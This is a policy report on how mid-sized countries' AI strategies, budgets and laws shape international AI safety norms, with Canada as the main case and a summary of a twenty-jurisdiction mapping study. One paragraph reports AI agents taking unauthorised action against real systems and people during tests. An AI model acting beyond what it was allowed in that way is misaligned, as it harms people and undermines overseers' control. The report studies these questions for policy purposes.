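# How mid-sized countries' national AI strategies shape international norms on AI safety

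## Which countries are meant, and what it means to shape a norm

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable AI models, and people in every other country live with the results. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the US, about 10% in China and 18% everywhere else. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the UK and Hong Kong. Researchers pick that list by hand, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors has an employer, so the exact numbers matter much less than the large gap between China and South Korea.

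A model's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or giving useful advice on making a biological weapon, come from its training and carry over to every product built on it. A government in Seoul or Nairobi can regulate the bank or hospital that uses the product, but it has much less power over the company in California that trained the model. Even so, many such governments have published national AI strategies that promise both a domestic AI industry and a voice in how developers make AI safe. Whether the second promise is worth anything depends on what counts as a voice and on which models and countries are meant.

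### The models

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces "general-purpose AI" as a legal idea to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is trained on a large amount of data, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, while a program that only reads chest X-rays doesn't qualify. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the best of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one.

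Capability is hard to measure, so some laws use a stand-in, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) needed to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. Outsiders can't easily check whether a model exceeds either threshold. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing basic details of their largest training runs, and outsiders have to estimate compute from hardware and running time. Training compute also keeps rising, so a fixed threshold that picks out the frontier this year will in time include models well behind it.

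### The countries

States below the great powers are usually called "middle powers", but international-relations scholars have never agreed on what the term means. Some rank states by material and military strength. Others look at whether a state gets its way in multilateral bodies through coalitions and committees. Still others accept a government's description of itself. The countries that matter for AI can count as middle powers under one definition but not another. Judged by size, the city-state of Singapore looks too small to qualify and India, the world's most populous country, looks too big.

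Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, uses it for countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. Because this definition includes the aim, a country that loses interest leaves the group, which makes it harder to judge how often the aim succeeds. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power in AI by its position, as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. They chose this over another common shorthand, "the most advanced economies" outside the US and China, because that would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft rules for model providers are among the most demanding they found.

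This report uses a similar definition. A mid-sized country is a state other than the US and China that hosts no frontier AI developer but has influence as a market, regulator, research base or diplomatic actor. "Mid-sized" is a loose label for that position, as the awkward cases show.

France and Canada nearly fail the test because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues include the two countries because outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 indicated that neither company had trained a model above California's 10^26 threshold. This is a weak reason, since one large training run could cross the threshold, and that would not by itself put Mistral level with OpenAI or Google. A stronger reason to include France is that the French government could regulate its own developers as strictly as it liked without affecting the most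 capable models.

The UK is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which does much of Google's frontier research, is based in London. By ownership it is American, since its parent company is in California, and Stanford HAI attributes DeepMind's research to Google when it counts models by organisation. But Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as governing companies they "cannot license or tax", which is too strong for Britain, because a frontier laboratory has offices and staff under the jurisdiction of British courts. Evidence from the UK may therefore make middle powers as a whole look more influential than they are.

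India is included because of its position, not its size. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, uses a more informative label, "technological swing states", for middle powers that have technical capacity and room to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Tran's cases are India, South Korea and Singapore. Tran argues that the US and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a third country with trusted auditors and certifiers can shape the rules by acting as a go-between. This role is different from inventing a norm, and a small state could fill it as well as a large one.

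Although the European Union isn't a country, EU law counts here as something mid-sized countries do together. Member states write their own AI strategies but share one AI law, so most of what France or Germany can legally demand of a model developer is decided at the EU level. The EU's successes are not evidence that a country acting alone could do the same, because a market of 27 states can demand things that Chile cannot.

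### The strategies

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out what a country wants from AI and how it plans to get it. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) calls such strategies a hybrid of policy and discourse because they allocate resources and set rules but also offer "imaginaries", or shared pictures of a desirable future. Part of the audience is abroad. *The global AI race*, an interview about the same research from the Berlin internet institute HIIG, describes the strategies as both technology policy and national positioning. The mix varies a lot between countries. China's plan, for example, gave more precise technical specifications for bringing AI into manufacturing than the French and American papers did.

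A strategy is weaker than a law, because no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. It is also weaker than a budget, because the sums in a strategy may still need a parliament's vote, or may be private investment that a minister hopes to attract. Stanford HAI, which tracks these documents, cautions that a published strategy shows policy intent, not how well the government carried it out. The number of strategies is still growing, and more than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. According to Chatham House, dozens of countries now have strategies for "sovereign AI", which roughly means enough domestic control over chips, models or data to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers.

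A paragraph on AI safety in a national strategy is an announcement, and it has influence only if someone outside the country acts because of it.

### Norms and how they spread

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should act, whether or not it is law. Some norms rest on binding law, which authorities can enforce with penalties. Others rest on soft law, meaning guidance, declarations and voluntary codes, which work through reputation or the fear that binding rules will follow. The two can be hard to separate. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps companies meet legal duties.

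*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives what is probably the best-known account of how norms spread. It defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and divides a norm's life cycle into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some accepted practice is wrong. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs need a platform, such as a campaign group or a standing international organisation. If they win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. States then adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to belong,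 or want other governments to think well of them. In the third stage, internalisation, the norm becomes habit and people stop arguing about it, which is why few governments today debate whether women should vote.

Votes for women are also the most encouraging case for a mid-sized country. New Zealand, Australia and Finland granted them first, and the US and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. The norm spread slowly at first. The American campaign began with the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries to adopt the norm. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all countries have adopted them. Many norms never reach it, including temperance, whose movement shared many organisers with the suffrage campaign.

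Finnemore and Sikkink add that states differ in weight, so mid-sized countries may not be able to establish a norm just by organising a third of all states. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. When campaigners sought a ban on land mines in the 1990s, France and Britain were critical because they made mines, and a country that neither made nor used them was not. By that test, most mid-sized countries are not critical to a norm on frontier AI, because their promise not to train dangerous models would not remove any. The exceptions would be countries that hold something developers need, such as a large market or a part of the chip supply chain.

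The norm against landmines spread even though the US stayed out of the mine treaty, so critical states need not be unanimous. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. Every country that gave up its mines made some ground safer regardless of what the US did, but a holdout that trains the most capable AI models can undo much of the benefit for everyone else.

The theory needs one adjustment to fit AI, because Finnemore and Sikkink write mainly about how states behave, and AI safety norms mostly concern how companies behave. Their distinction between whether a norm exists and whether it is obeyed still applies. American officials kept defending the use of mines in South Korea, and their felt need to explain themselves is evidence that they recognised the norm they were breaking. An AI safety norm could likewise be real and widely endorsed without changing how any company releases a model.

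### Five steps of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a borrowed phrase to a new American law, so it helps to divide it into levels. Suppose the government of a country of ten million people writes in its AI strategy that outside experts should test every frontier model before release to see whether it could help someone with biological weapons. The country's influence could reach any of five levels.

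1. Others adopt the wording. Thirty governments sign a summit declaration with that sentence in it.
2. Others copy the institution. The country sets up a small testing body, and two neighbours set up their own.
3. Companies make a commitment. A developer in California promises to give such bodies access to its models before release.
4. Companies change their practice. The testers find a fault, and the developer holds the model back for three weeks to fix it.
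5. The US or China changes law or policy. Congress makes the test a condition of release.

The steps run roughly from easiest to hardest. Real cases can skip steps, and an unenforced law may do less good than a company's informal practice. The tipping points in norm theory mostly concern the first two steps, which governments take. In the invented case, a norm could spread through a hundred foreign ministries at step 1, but no model would be any safer until step 4.

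### Who gets the credit

Even at step 4, it is hard to tell who caused a change. According to Stanford HAI's list of events in 2025, the European Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 July, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. On 29 September, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. A developer that published a fuller safety protocol that October could have been responding to any of the three, including the American law.

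A company that changes its safety practices may also be responding to its own mistakes. In July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each published accounts of AI agents (models that independently carry out tasks on a computer) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. These incidents could explain why a company then locked down its test environments, even without influence from a foreign regulator. But one of the accounts came from the UK's own institute, so Britain, as a mid-sized country, may deserve some of the credit. Pressure from customers is another possible cause, since a bank that will not buy a model without an outside audit can get one done with no government involved.

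Several kinds of evidence can help show whether one jurisdiction's rules influenced lawmakers or companies elsewhere, though none is conclusive. Dates are the weakest, because companies see drafts years ahead and may act early. Wording is somewhat better. California's law relies on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no direct counterparts in the EU's rules, and this is slight evidence against California having copied the EU. Differences between markets are more useful still. If a company does something only for its European customers, European law is the likely cause. When a company does the same thing everywhere, the law's influence may have spread beyond Europe, or the company may have wanted to do it anyway.

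Companies can also influence the codes that governments write. Officials often start a draft from what the leading companies already do, so a close match between a code and company conduct may show only that the companies shaped the code. A company's own explanation of its conduct is useful, but the company has reason to exaggerate a regulator's influence if it wants the regulator's favor, or to deny that influence if the two are in conflict.

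## What national AI strategies pay for: research clusters, computing power and companies

A government can promise to help make AI safe without spending anything, so its budget is usually a better guide to its priorities than the text of its strategy. Most of the money in national AI strategies pays for researchers, computers, domestic models, stakes in companies, deals with foreign suppliers, and help for people and businesses to use AI, and safety work competes with all of these for funding.

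### How each kind of spending is supposed to work

The oldest approach is to fund researchers. A research chair gives a professor several years of guaranteed money, enough to hire students and run experiments. An institute brings together many such professors and corporate partners who want to hire from it. Governments hope that famous researchers will attract others, that their students will stay in the country, and that some of those students will start companies. The weakness is that people and ideas can leave. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, which grew out of the UK's research system. Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, and British AI researchers then steadily moved to the US or left academia for better pay.

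Governments also fund computing power because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few universities can afford, and researchers who rent them from Amazon or Microsoft become dependent on an American company. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from US-headquartered companies even when it is stored abroad, and Chatham House reports growing concern about this among American allies. A government can respond by building its own supercomputer, subsidising researchers' rental costs, or guaranteeing customers to a private company that builds a data centre in the country. All of these give it more control over where the data is stored and who can use the machines, but the chips still come from abroad.

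Some governments also pay for language models. Singapore's SEA-LION, Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Spain's Alia handle languages that American developers have less reason to get right. Switzerland's Apertus is fully open so that outsiders can audit it, though this does not make American models any safer. These projects are affordable because they don't try to match the most advanced models. They also teach local people how large models work, which is useful for safety.

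Subsidies and loans reduce a company's costs. An equity stake also makes the state a part-owner, which may allow it to discourage a foreign takeover. But it gives the government a conflict of interest, since strict rules for AI developers could reduce the value of its shares.

Deals with foreign suppliers are the quickest way to get computing power. The United Arab Emirates will host OpenAI's first data-centre project outside the US, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Singapore works with Amazon's cloud business to help companies adopt AI. Saudi Arabia funds its own Arabic models through a state-owned company, HUMAIN, but also uses Huawei's cloud. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which covers these cases, treats aligning with one superpower as a legitimate strategy, alongside specialising in one part of the supply chain, sharing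 resources with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. According to the paper, no middle power is likely to become self-sufficient.

The remaining money supports adoption and skills through training courses, loans for small businesses that buy AI tools, and software for the civil service. The economic argument for this is strong because a country can get most of the productivity gains from AI without inventing it, just as it can benefit from electricity without making turbines. Adoption spending has little effect on how developers build frontier models, except that a country with more paying users is a more valuable market.

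### Canada: from professors to data centres

Canada is the most informative single case because it has tried nearly all of these instruments, starting with research. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton had worked on neural networks and machine learning for decades. By the mid-2010s, American companies were hiring their students and sometimes the professors themselves, including Hinton, who joined Google in 2013.

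The federal government responded in its 2017 budget with the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which is widely considered the first national AI strategy. It gave C$125 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds researchers across many universities. CIFAR used the money for research chairs and for three institutes in cities where the field was already strong: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The professors kept their university posts, so the government didn't have to build a national laboratory. This was a cheap and sensible design for a country that already had the researchers and mainly wanted to stop them from leaving.

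In 2021 Canada renewed its national AI strategy with C$443.8 million over ten years. This included C$185 million for turning research into products, C$162.2 million for attracting and keeping academics, and C$8.6 million for technical standards.

Canada's AI funding shifted towards computing power in 2024. *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, describes a commitment of C$2 billion over five years to attract private investment in data centres, build public supercomputers, and help pay for computing time through an AI Compute Access Fund. The next budget included C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from funds the previous budget had already set aside, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Only C$125.6 million,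 or about 14%, was new, so adding up Canada's annual announcements would count some of the money twice.

Progress on the public supercomputer has been slow. The government opened applications to build it in April 2026, two years after first announcing it (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026).

Canada's current strategy, *AI for All*, dates from June 2026. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes it as building on the 2017 strategy but shifting the focus from research and talent to adoption, sovereignty and infrastructure. The sums in the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) fit that description. These items appear to be new commitments, and exclude money from earlier budgets and a C$500 million loan programme at a state-owned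 bank.

| Item in *AI for All* | C$ million |
|---|---|
| More subsidised computing time for small and medium-sized companies | 700 |
| Regional programme for AI adoption and commercialisation | 500 |
| Growth fund that can take stakes in AI companies | 500 |
| First "AI mission", in health | 200 |
| Commercialisation programmes at the three institutes | 130 |
| National health data space | 100 |
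| Expansion of VITAL, a hospital data platform | 100 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| AI tools for artists and creators | 50 |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | 30 |
| **Total (own sum)** | **2,360** |

The table leaves out commitments that have no price in the strategy, such as an increase in CIFAR's chairs from 130 to nearly 200. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the three institutes and the safety institute together receive more than C$200 million. The table accounts for C$180 million of that, and some of the rest may be for the chairs. Even at the institutes, the largest priced item is for starting companies.

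Two larger decisions followed. The federal government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, the Toronto model developer. Ministers describe Cohere as one of only a handful of "frontier model companies" in the world, which is a generous use of the term. Gowling WLG, a Canadian law firm, reports in *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) that ministers expect the investment to support at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs by 2030. If jobs were the only return, each would cost up to C$1.6 million, so the deal has to be justified by sovereignty or by the future value of the shares. Outsiders can't check the case based on share value because the government has declined to publish the terms.

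The other decision came in the federal budget of 5 November 2026, in which the government promised Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of computing power. In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), an interview on a Canadian technology news site, AI minister Evan Solomon described two tools he might use. With an offtake agreement, the government commits to buying computing power from a data centre and resells it to Canadian companies. With a backstop, the government gives the builder financial guarantees. Solomon said the government had not yet chosen the exact tools, so the 500 megawatts is still only a target. It would cover about 9% of the 5,500 megawatts that Canada's commercial users will need by 2030, according to an estimate the government cited in its June strategy.

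### What Canada has to show for it

Canada's strategy seems to have roughly met its designers' goals for talent. CIFAR has funded more than 150 researchers through its chairs since 2017, and all three institutes are still running. The Government of Canada also reports more than 3,500 companies developing AI and C$3.1 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025, the fifth-highest total in the world.

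These figures don't show what the strategy caused. They are a government's figures about its own programme, and some of these researchers would have stayed in Canada anyway. A better test would compare where professors who received chairs were working five years later with where similar professors who just missed out were working. The figures on companies and investment also don't separate the institutes' effect from that of a worldwide AI boom. Canada also remains a small producer of leading models.

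The evidence on what leaves Canada is more worrying. Some of it comes from the government, which states in its June strategy that nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with their headquarters abroad. The figure could mislead, because "Canadian-led" may include companies founded by Canadians who had already moved to California. In those cases Canada lost the founders but never had the companies. Either way, the government believes that foreign companies too often commercialize Canadian research.

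The American chipmaker AMD's agreement to buy Taalas, a Toronto chip startup, illustrates the problem. BetaKit's *What does a budget "about entrepreneurs" look like?* gives the price as US$2.9 billion, more than the entire June package. Solomon complained to BetaKit that in such cases "we lose the IP and the company headquarters". The government is now trying to make capital easier to find at home. The 2025 budget provides C$1.75 billion for this. According to The Logic, a business news site, C$1 billion is for the government's main venture capital programme and C$750 million is for companies at an early stage of growth. Mila and the investment firm Inovia also launched a US$100 million private fund in January 2026 to back companies that come out of universities.

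Canada's businesses also made little use of AI, despite the country's years of strong AI research. Only about 12% of firms used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government's target is 60% by 2034. Gowling WLG's summary of the 2026 budget gives a more recent figure of 19.2%, up from 6.1% in 2024. Most of that rise came too early for the June strategy to have caused it.

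### Norway: a smaller version of the same idea

Norway has no company like Cohere to protect, and its spending focuses more on research. In 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least one billion kroner, roughly US$100 million, for AI research over five years. After a competition, the Research Council of Norway chose six national centres in 2025, working on subjects from trustworthy AI to robotics and the creative arts. Each centre brings together several universities and outside partners, so the money funds a network rather than a few large institutes like Canada's three.

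Norwegian researchers have Olivia, a national supercomputer that opened in 2025 and has about 300 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips. That is enough for serious academic work and for adapting existing models to Norwegian. But Olivia is far smaller than the sites the EU wants to build, which would have up to 100,000 chips each, according to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

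AI Norway (KI-Norge), part of the government's digitalisation agency, advises businesses and public bodies on using AI responsibly and gives them a place to try out products under guidance. Its job is to support adoption, and it does not test frontier models for dangerous abilities, although it is sometimes mentioned alongside AI safety institutes.

### Seven countries side by side

The table below uses headline sums from government announcements and Chatham House's account of the sovereign AI programmes. The year shown is when each sum was announced, and governments may have added money since. The sums cover different periods and different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

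| Country | Main strategy | Public money | Computing power | Research institutions | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | *AI for All* (June 2026) | C$2.3–2.7bn, plus up to C$1.6bn for Cohere | Public supercomputer planned; access to 500 MW promised | Mila, Vector, Amii | C$50m for the safety institute; C$150m for LawZero |
| UK | AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | About £2bn (2025) | Public research capacity to grow twentyfold by 2030 | Alan Turing Institute | £100m to start what became the AI Security Institute (2023) |
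| France | National strategy, third phase (February 2025) | €1.5bn for the first phase (2018) | Large campus with Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX | Inria and university clusters | Safety institute that pools existing agencies (2025) |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI programme (June 2025) | About 10tn won for 2026 | 260,000 Nvidia chips, mostly for companies (2025 deal) | ETRI, KAIST | Safety institute inside ETRI, a state laboratory (2024) |
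| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0 (December 2023) | Over S$1bn over five years (2024) | Partly through Amazon's cloud | AI Singapore | S$50m for a centre that became the safety institute (2022) |
| Norway | National strategy (January 2020) | At least NOK 1bn over five years (2023) | Olivia supercomputer | Six national AI centres | Part of the centres' research money |
| UAE | AI strategy to 2031 (2017) | Hard to separate from partners' money | 1 GW cluster with OpenAI | MBZUAI, Technology Innovation Institute | No separate headline sum |

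Several much larger figures are deliberately excluded from the public-money column. South Korea's $75 billion headline figure for its sovereign AI programme is best read as a target for public and private money together. The UAE has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. President Macron announced €109 billion for France in February 2025, nearly all of it from private and foreign investors. Canada's 2026 budget highlights a planned C$52.5 billion data-centre hub in Saskatchewan, which the telecoms company Bell Canada would pay for. These plans are better evidence of a country's electricity and land than of its AI policy, because the governments lose little of their own money if the plans fall through, and most of the computing power will go to whoever pays for it if they succeed.

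### The safety institute's share

In April 2024 Canada's federal government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package, including C$50 million for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute's share, about 2.1%, is a rough measure of how much of the package went to safety.

The June 2026 strategy contains another C$50 million for the institute, which BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) describes as a top-up. This is again 2.1% of the itemised total above (50 ÷ 2,360). The total is uncertain, but the share is about 2% on each of the available figures. BetaKit's total is C$2.3 billion and Gowling WLG's is C$2.7 billion, which would lower the share to 1.9%. The two health-data projects may also be the C$200 million health mission under other names, since together they cost exactly that amount. Counting that money only once gives a total of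 C$2.16 billion and a share of 2.3%.

The government chose the same sum and almost exactly the same proportion in both packages, although in the time between them, AI models became far more capable and their developers began to report much more serious risks. Over the strategy's five years, C$50 million is C$10 million a year, enough to pay for a few dozen good researchers and some computing time.

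Canada also funds AI safety work outside the institute. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments announced C$150 million and €100 million respectively for LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and can oversee other AI systems. Canada's contribution is three times the institute's new money. Including LawZero and Cohere in the total raises safety's share to between 4% and 5%. A further C$176.3 million over five years would set up a commission for digital safety and data protection, but that money would pay for work on harmful content, chatbots and privacy, not for checking whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

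LawZero is also partly an industrial project. The strategy lists it under "Scaling Canadian Champions", next to Cohere, and the government hopes that safe models will sell. If the project works, one payment will have served both growth and safety, which is unusual. But research on a new way of building AI can fail, and a testing body is useful even if it does.

### Beside the frontier companies

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, almost $2 billion a day, according to a count made after their first-quarter results (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

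Even the higher estimate for *AI for All* comes to US$1.9 billion, at the exchange rate in Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services* (2026), where C$1 billion is about US$698 million. The four companies planned to spend that much in a little under a day. The government's stake in Cohere would add thirteen or fourteen hours of their spending, and the safety institute's C$50 million equals about 25 minutes. South Korea's $75 billion looks much more substantial at about 10% of the companies' annual total, or five weeks of their spending, but it includes private money and will take several years to spend.

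The comparison is slightly unfair, because the companies are building data centres that serve customers all over the world and expect to earn the money back, while a research chair produces knowledge that anyone can use. But it does show that Canada can't hope to shape frontier AI by outspending its developers. Nor can the EU, even with the €20 billion that ECFR reports for its largest computing sites. If public money buys influence over safety, it has to do so in areas where small sums can achieve a lot, such as research, testing and trained staff.

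By that standard the allocation looks odd. The extra C$700 million for computing time is fourteen times the safety institute's new funding. It will help Canadian startups but will hardly change the global balance of computing power.

### What the stated aims reveal

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched *AI for All* with C$200 billion of extra economic growth, 250,000 jobs and 60% adoption as its main targets. The jobs and adoption targets have deadlines. There is no equivalent target for safety, such as how many models the institute should test, or how quickly. In the strategy, the government calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and argues that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. This argument treats safety as a means to adoption. It is a reasonable case for safer chatbots and honest labels on AI-generated images, because users notice these. It is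 weaker for rare catastrophic risks, because people may adopt a product whose worst dangers fall on others.

Sovereignty is the other main aim, and a large share of the money goes towards it through computing power and stakes in companies. By the autumn, security had become more prominent. The Government of Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), a chapter of the November budget, puts the safe use of AI alongside defence, cybercrime and disaster response. The government is also considering a Technology Stability Board, which would assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control, according to BetaKit's *What’s in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026). The board is the most direct commitment to frontier safety in any of Canada's plans, but so far it is only an idea to explore and has no budget of its own.

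Other countries have a different mix of aims. Chatham House found that Britain emphasises defence, Japan emphasises productivity as its workforce shrinks, and Singapore and India emphasise better public services. South Korea's lead strategist wants freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the race between the US and China. None of these countries is pursuing sovereign AI mainly to prevent catastrophic accidents. ECFR judges that most middle powers are currently uninterested in cooperating on AI governance and put innovation first in their national strategies.

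A government can care about safety and still spend little on it, because rules cost much less than supercomputers. A law requiring developers to submit their models for testing could matter more than anything in the tables above, and companies would bear most of the cost. Canada, however, has not made up for its modest safety spending with stricter law. Geist (2026) points out in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government has no plans for AI-specific regulation and is relying on updated privacy rules instead.

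## What the strategies and laws say about safety

Canada, like many other countries, promises safe AI without a law to back the promise. Most national AI strategies include some safety goal, and governments can pursue nearly all of these goals without requiring anything of the companies that build frontier models.

### What governments say they will do

Governments commonly aim to lead the world in trustworthy AI. Britain's first national AI strategy, from 2021, aimed for the world's most trusted and innovation-friendly system of AI governance. These two aims can conflict when a government has to decide whether to delay a product.

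Britain also wants to bring other governments together on AI. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

Several governments promise to test models. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the government would work with frontier companies to run "scientifically informed tests" of new capabilities. Singapore's government promised in its 2023 strategy to test frontier models itself. In 2026, Canada's government promised to expand its AI safety institute.

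Governments also promise to align with partners, which makes AI safer only if those partners want safer AI. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland led twenty countries and the EU in calling for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). India, by contrast, has a partnership with the US that focuses partly on "pro-innovation regulation", according to an issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute.

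These promises commit a government to hosting meetings, staffing a laboratory and signing statements, but keeping them places no new duty on a developer in California.

### How much of it is binding

The mapping study by Schwab and colleagues, a working paper from August 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how far such ambitions have become law. Five researchers covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills that deal with general-purpose AI, and read the texts themselves rather than relying on summaries or news reports. They found 101 relevant documents and recorded each passage that gives someone a task, noting who has to do it and what happens if they don't.

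The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, which the researchers recorded when a complete search found nothing. Recording absences is useful because a blank in most policy databases could mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked for one. South Africa has no provisions in any area because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

The study covers four areas, which follow a model from development to accident.

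| Area | What the researchers looked for | Jurisdictions with a provision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a disaster | 16 | Under a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with an authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or check claims about it | 16 | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
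| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban on a use, ability or outcome, or a duty to watch for serious incidents | 18 (own count) | 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | 10, leaving out EU law in France and Germany | Only 3 of 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence |

By subject, the twenty look alike. Sixteen have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have something in all four. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen instead of sixteen. Germany and Taiwan are the doubtful cases. Germany reaches three only with the help of EU law, and the main table credits Taiwan with evaluation rules that the text says it lacks.)

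The jurisdictions differ in the legal force of their provisions. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own at national level. A jurisdiction can also cover all four areas with very little text, because a single sentence in a guidance note is enough to count as covering an area. Only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area, and none of Japan's provisions is binding.

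Fifteen of the twenty binding documents also impose duties without defining general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the non-binding documents define it. Existing definitions often describe what a model produces rather than how capable it is. Singapore's framework for generative AI, for example, covers a small image generator but would miss a highly capable model that didn't generate content. A government worried about biological weapons or loss of control would want a definition based on capability.

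The most important result for frontier safety is that only two of the 136 evaluation provisions in Schwab and colleagues' paper place a binding duty on the company that built the model. They count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as one of the two, so the claim in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty is slightly too strong. Most of the other provisions are advice, and 90 of the 136 allow or expect organisations to check themselves.

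Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 forbid an ability. This matters because testers can look for a dangerous ability before a model is released, whereas police can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it. The researchers found one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking.

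That last result may be too pessimistic, because the study leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules. It also leaves out voluntary commitments by companies. This matters most for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. The study counts the institute's published methods but not a company's promise to hand over a model.

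The measure also favours the EU because the researchers based their definitions partly on the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to help extract about 80% of the records, although a researcher checked each one against the original text. Counting provisions measures how much a government has written, but is a poor guide to what it can require. Australia has 45 provisions, the most outside the EU, but its binding ones apply only to particular sectors.

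These problems seem too small to overturn the main finding. A few missed laws would not explain why governments placed 19 of every 20 evaluation provisions outside binding law. A more serious limitation is that the study records what documents require, not what companies do, and the two seem to differ in Japan.

### Canada: a bill that died

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced a binding AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), as part of a larger privacy bill, but Parliament never passed it. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm, keep records, and notify the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Companies that broke these rules could have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of their global revenue, whichever was higher, with larger penalties for the worst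 offences.

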